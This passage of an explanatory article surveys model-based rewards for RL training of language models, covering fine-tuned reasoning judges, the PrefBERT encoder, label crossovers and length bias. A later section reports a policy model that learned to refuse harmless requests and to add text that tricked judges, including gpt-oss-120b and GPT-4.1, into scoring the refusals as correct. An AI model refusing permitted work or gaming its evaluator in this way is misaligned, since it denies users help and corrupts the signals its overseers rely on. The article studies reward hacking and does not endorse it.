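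The fine-tuned judge also beat gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied its labels and is almost four times its size. But Qwen3-32B was already slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning, so the crossover between those two models may be at zero labels. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B scored 1.5 points higher than prompting it. If that gain is real, the crossover between the two methods lies below 18,774 labels. The gain comes almost entirely from one competition, HMMT 2024. Averaged over the other four, it shrinks to 0.3 points, while the fine-tuned judge's lead over gpt-oss-120b is still 2.7 points.

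Training had raised the judge's accuracy on the policy's answers by much more, from 70% to 81%. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that even an accurate judge can't help when the policy's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The judge also needs enough ability to benefit from the labels. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, its accuracy stayed at 57%, and it worked slightly worse as a reward than the untrained judge.

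### A small encoder as a reward

Reasoning judges take a lot of compute to use in training. Liu and colleagues used as many computers for their judge as for the policy. An encoder can score a response in one pass. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* with PrefBERT, a ModernBERT model with 150 million weights. It takes a reference answer and the policy's answer together and outputs a score between 0 and 1. They trained it with squared error on about 19,000 ratings.

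They then used it to train Qwen2.5 models on explanations, general instructions and longer writing tasks. GPT-4 rated the 3B model's responses 3.59 out of 5 before training and 3.98 afterwards. Training with a general reward model, 20 times larger and trained on 80,000 examples, gave a rating of 3.99. Training with simple measures of similarity to the reference answer lowered the ratings to 3.37 and 3.49.

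The general reward model's result may be partly due to length. Human evaluators found the responses it produced long and wordy, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses. Liang, Li and colleagues give an example in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier version of the same work, where the user asks for 66 words. The general model scores a 688-word answer 0.37 and a 58-word answer 0.22. PrefBERT scores them 0.45 and 0.82, and a human rated them 1 and 4.

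PrefBERT can be small partly because it is given reference answers, which indicate roughly what a good response contains and how long it should be. They also make it harder to exploit. But every training request needs a reference answer, and Li and colleagues used about 29,500 requests. They trained on each request only once, so PrefBERT's behaviour under longer training is unknown. They also didn't compare it with a prompted judge as the reward, so its crossover is unknown too.

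### When the policy fools the expert

The policies that kept earning higher grades from gpt-oss-120b had not become better assistants. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests and added text that made the judge treat the refusal as correct. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after its prompt was rewritten to include a warning about the trick.

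The responses also got undeserved wins from a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy won about 90% of the time. So using a large prompted judge instead of a fine-tuned one doesn't make the reward safe, and a policy trained against a fine-tuned judge that closely imitates a large one can learn to exploit the large judge's weaknesses.

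The results for stories and research plans call for caution mainly because Claude Opus supplied both the training judgements and the final scores, so a story that exploited its scoring preferences would count as recovered performance. When Ye and Benton trained directly on Opus's rewards for too long, the outputs collapsed into a narrow range, so the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand. The mathematics results are less vulnerable to such exploitation, because persuasive writing can't make a wrong competition answer correct.
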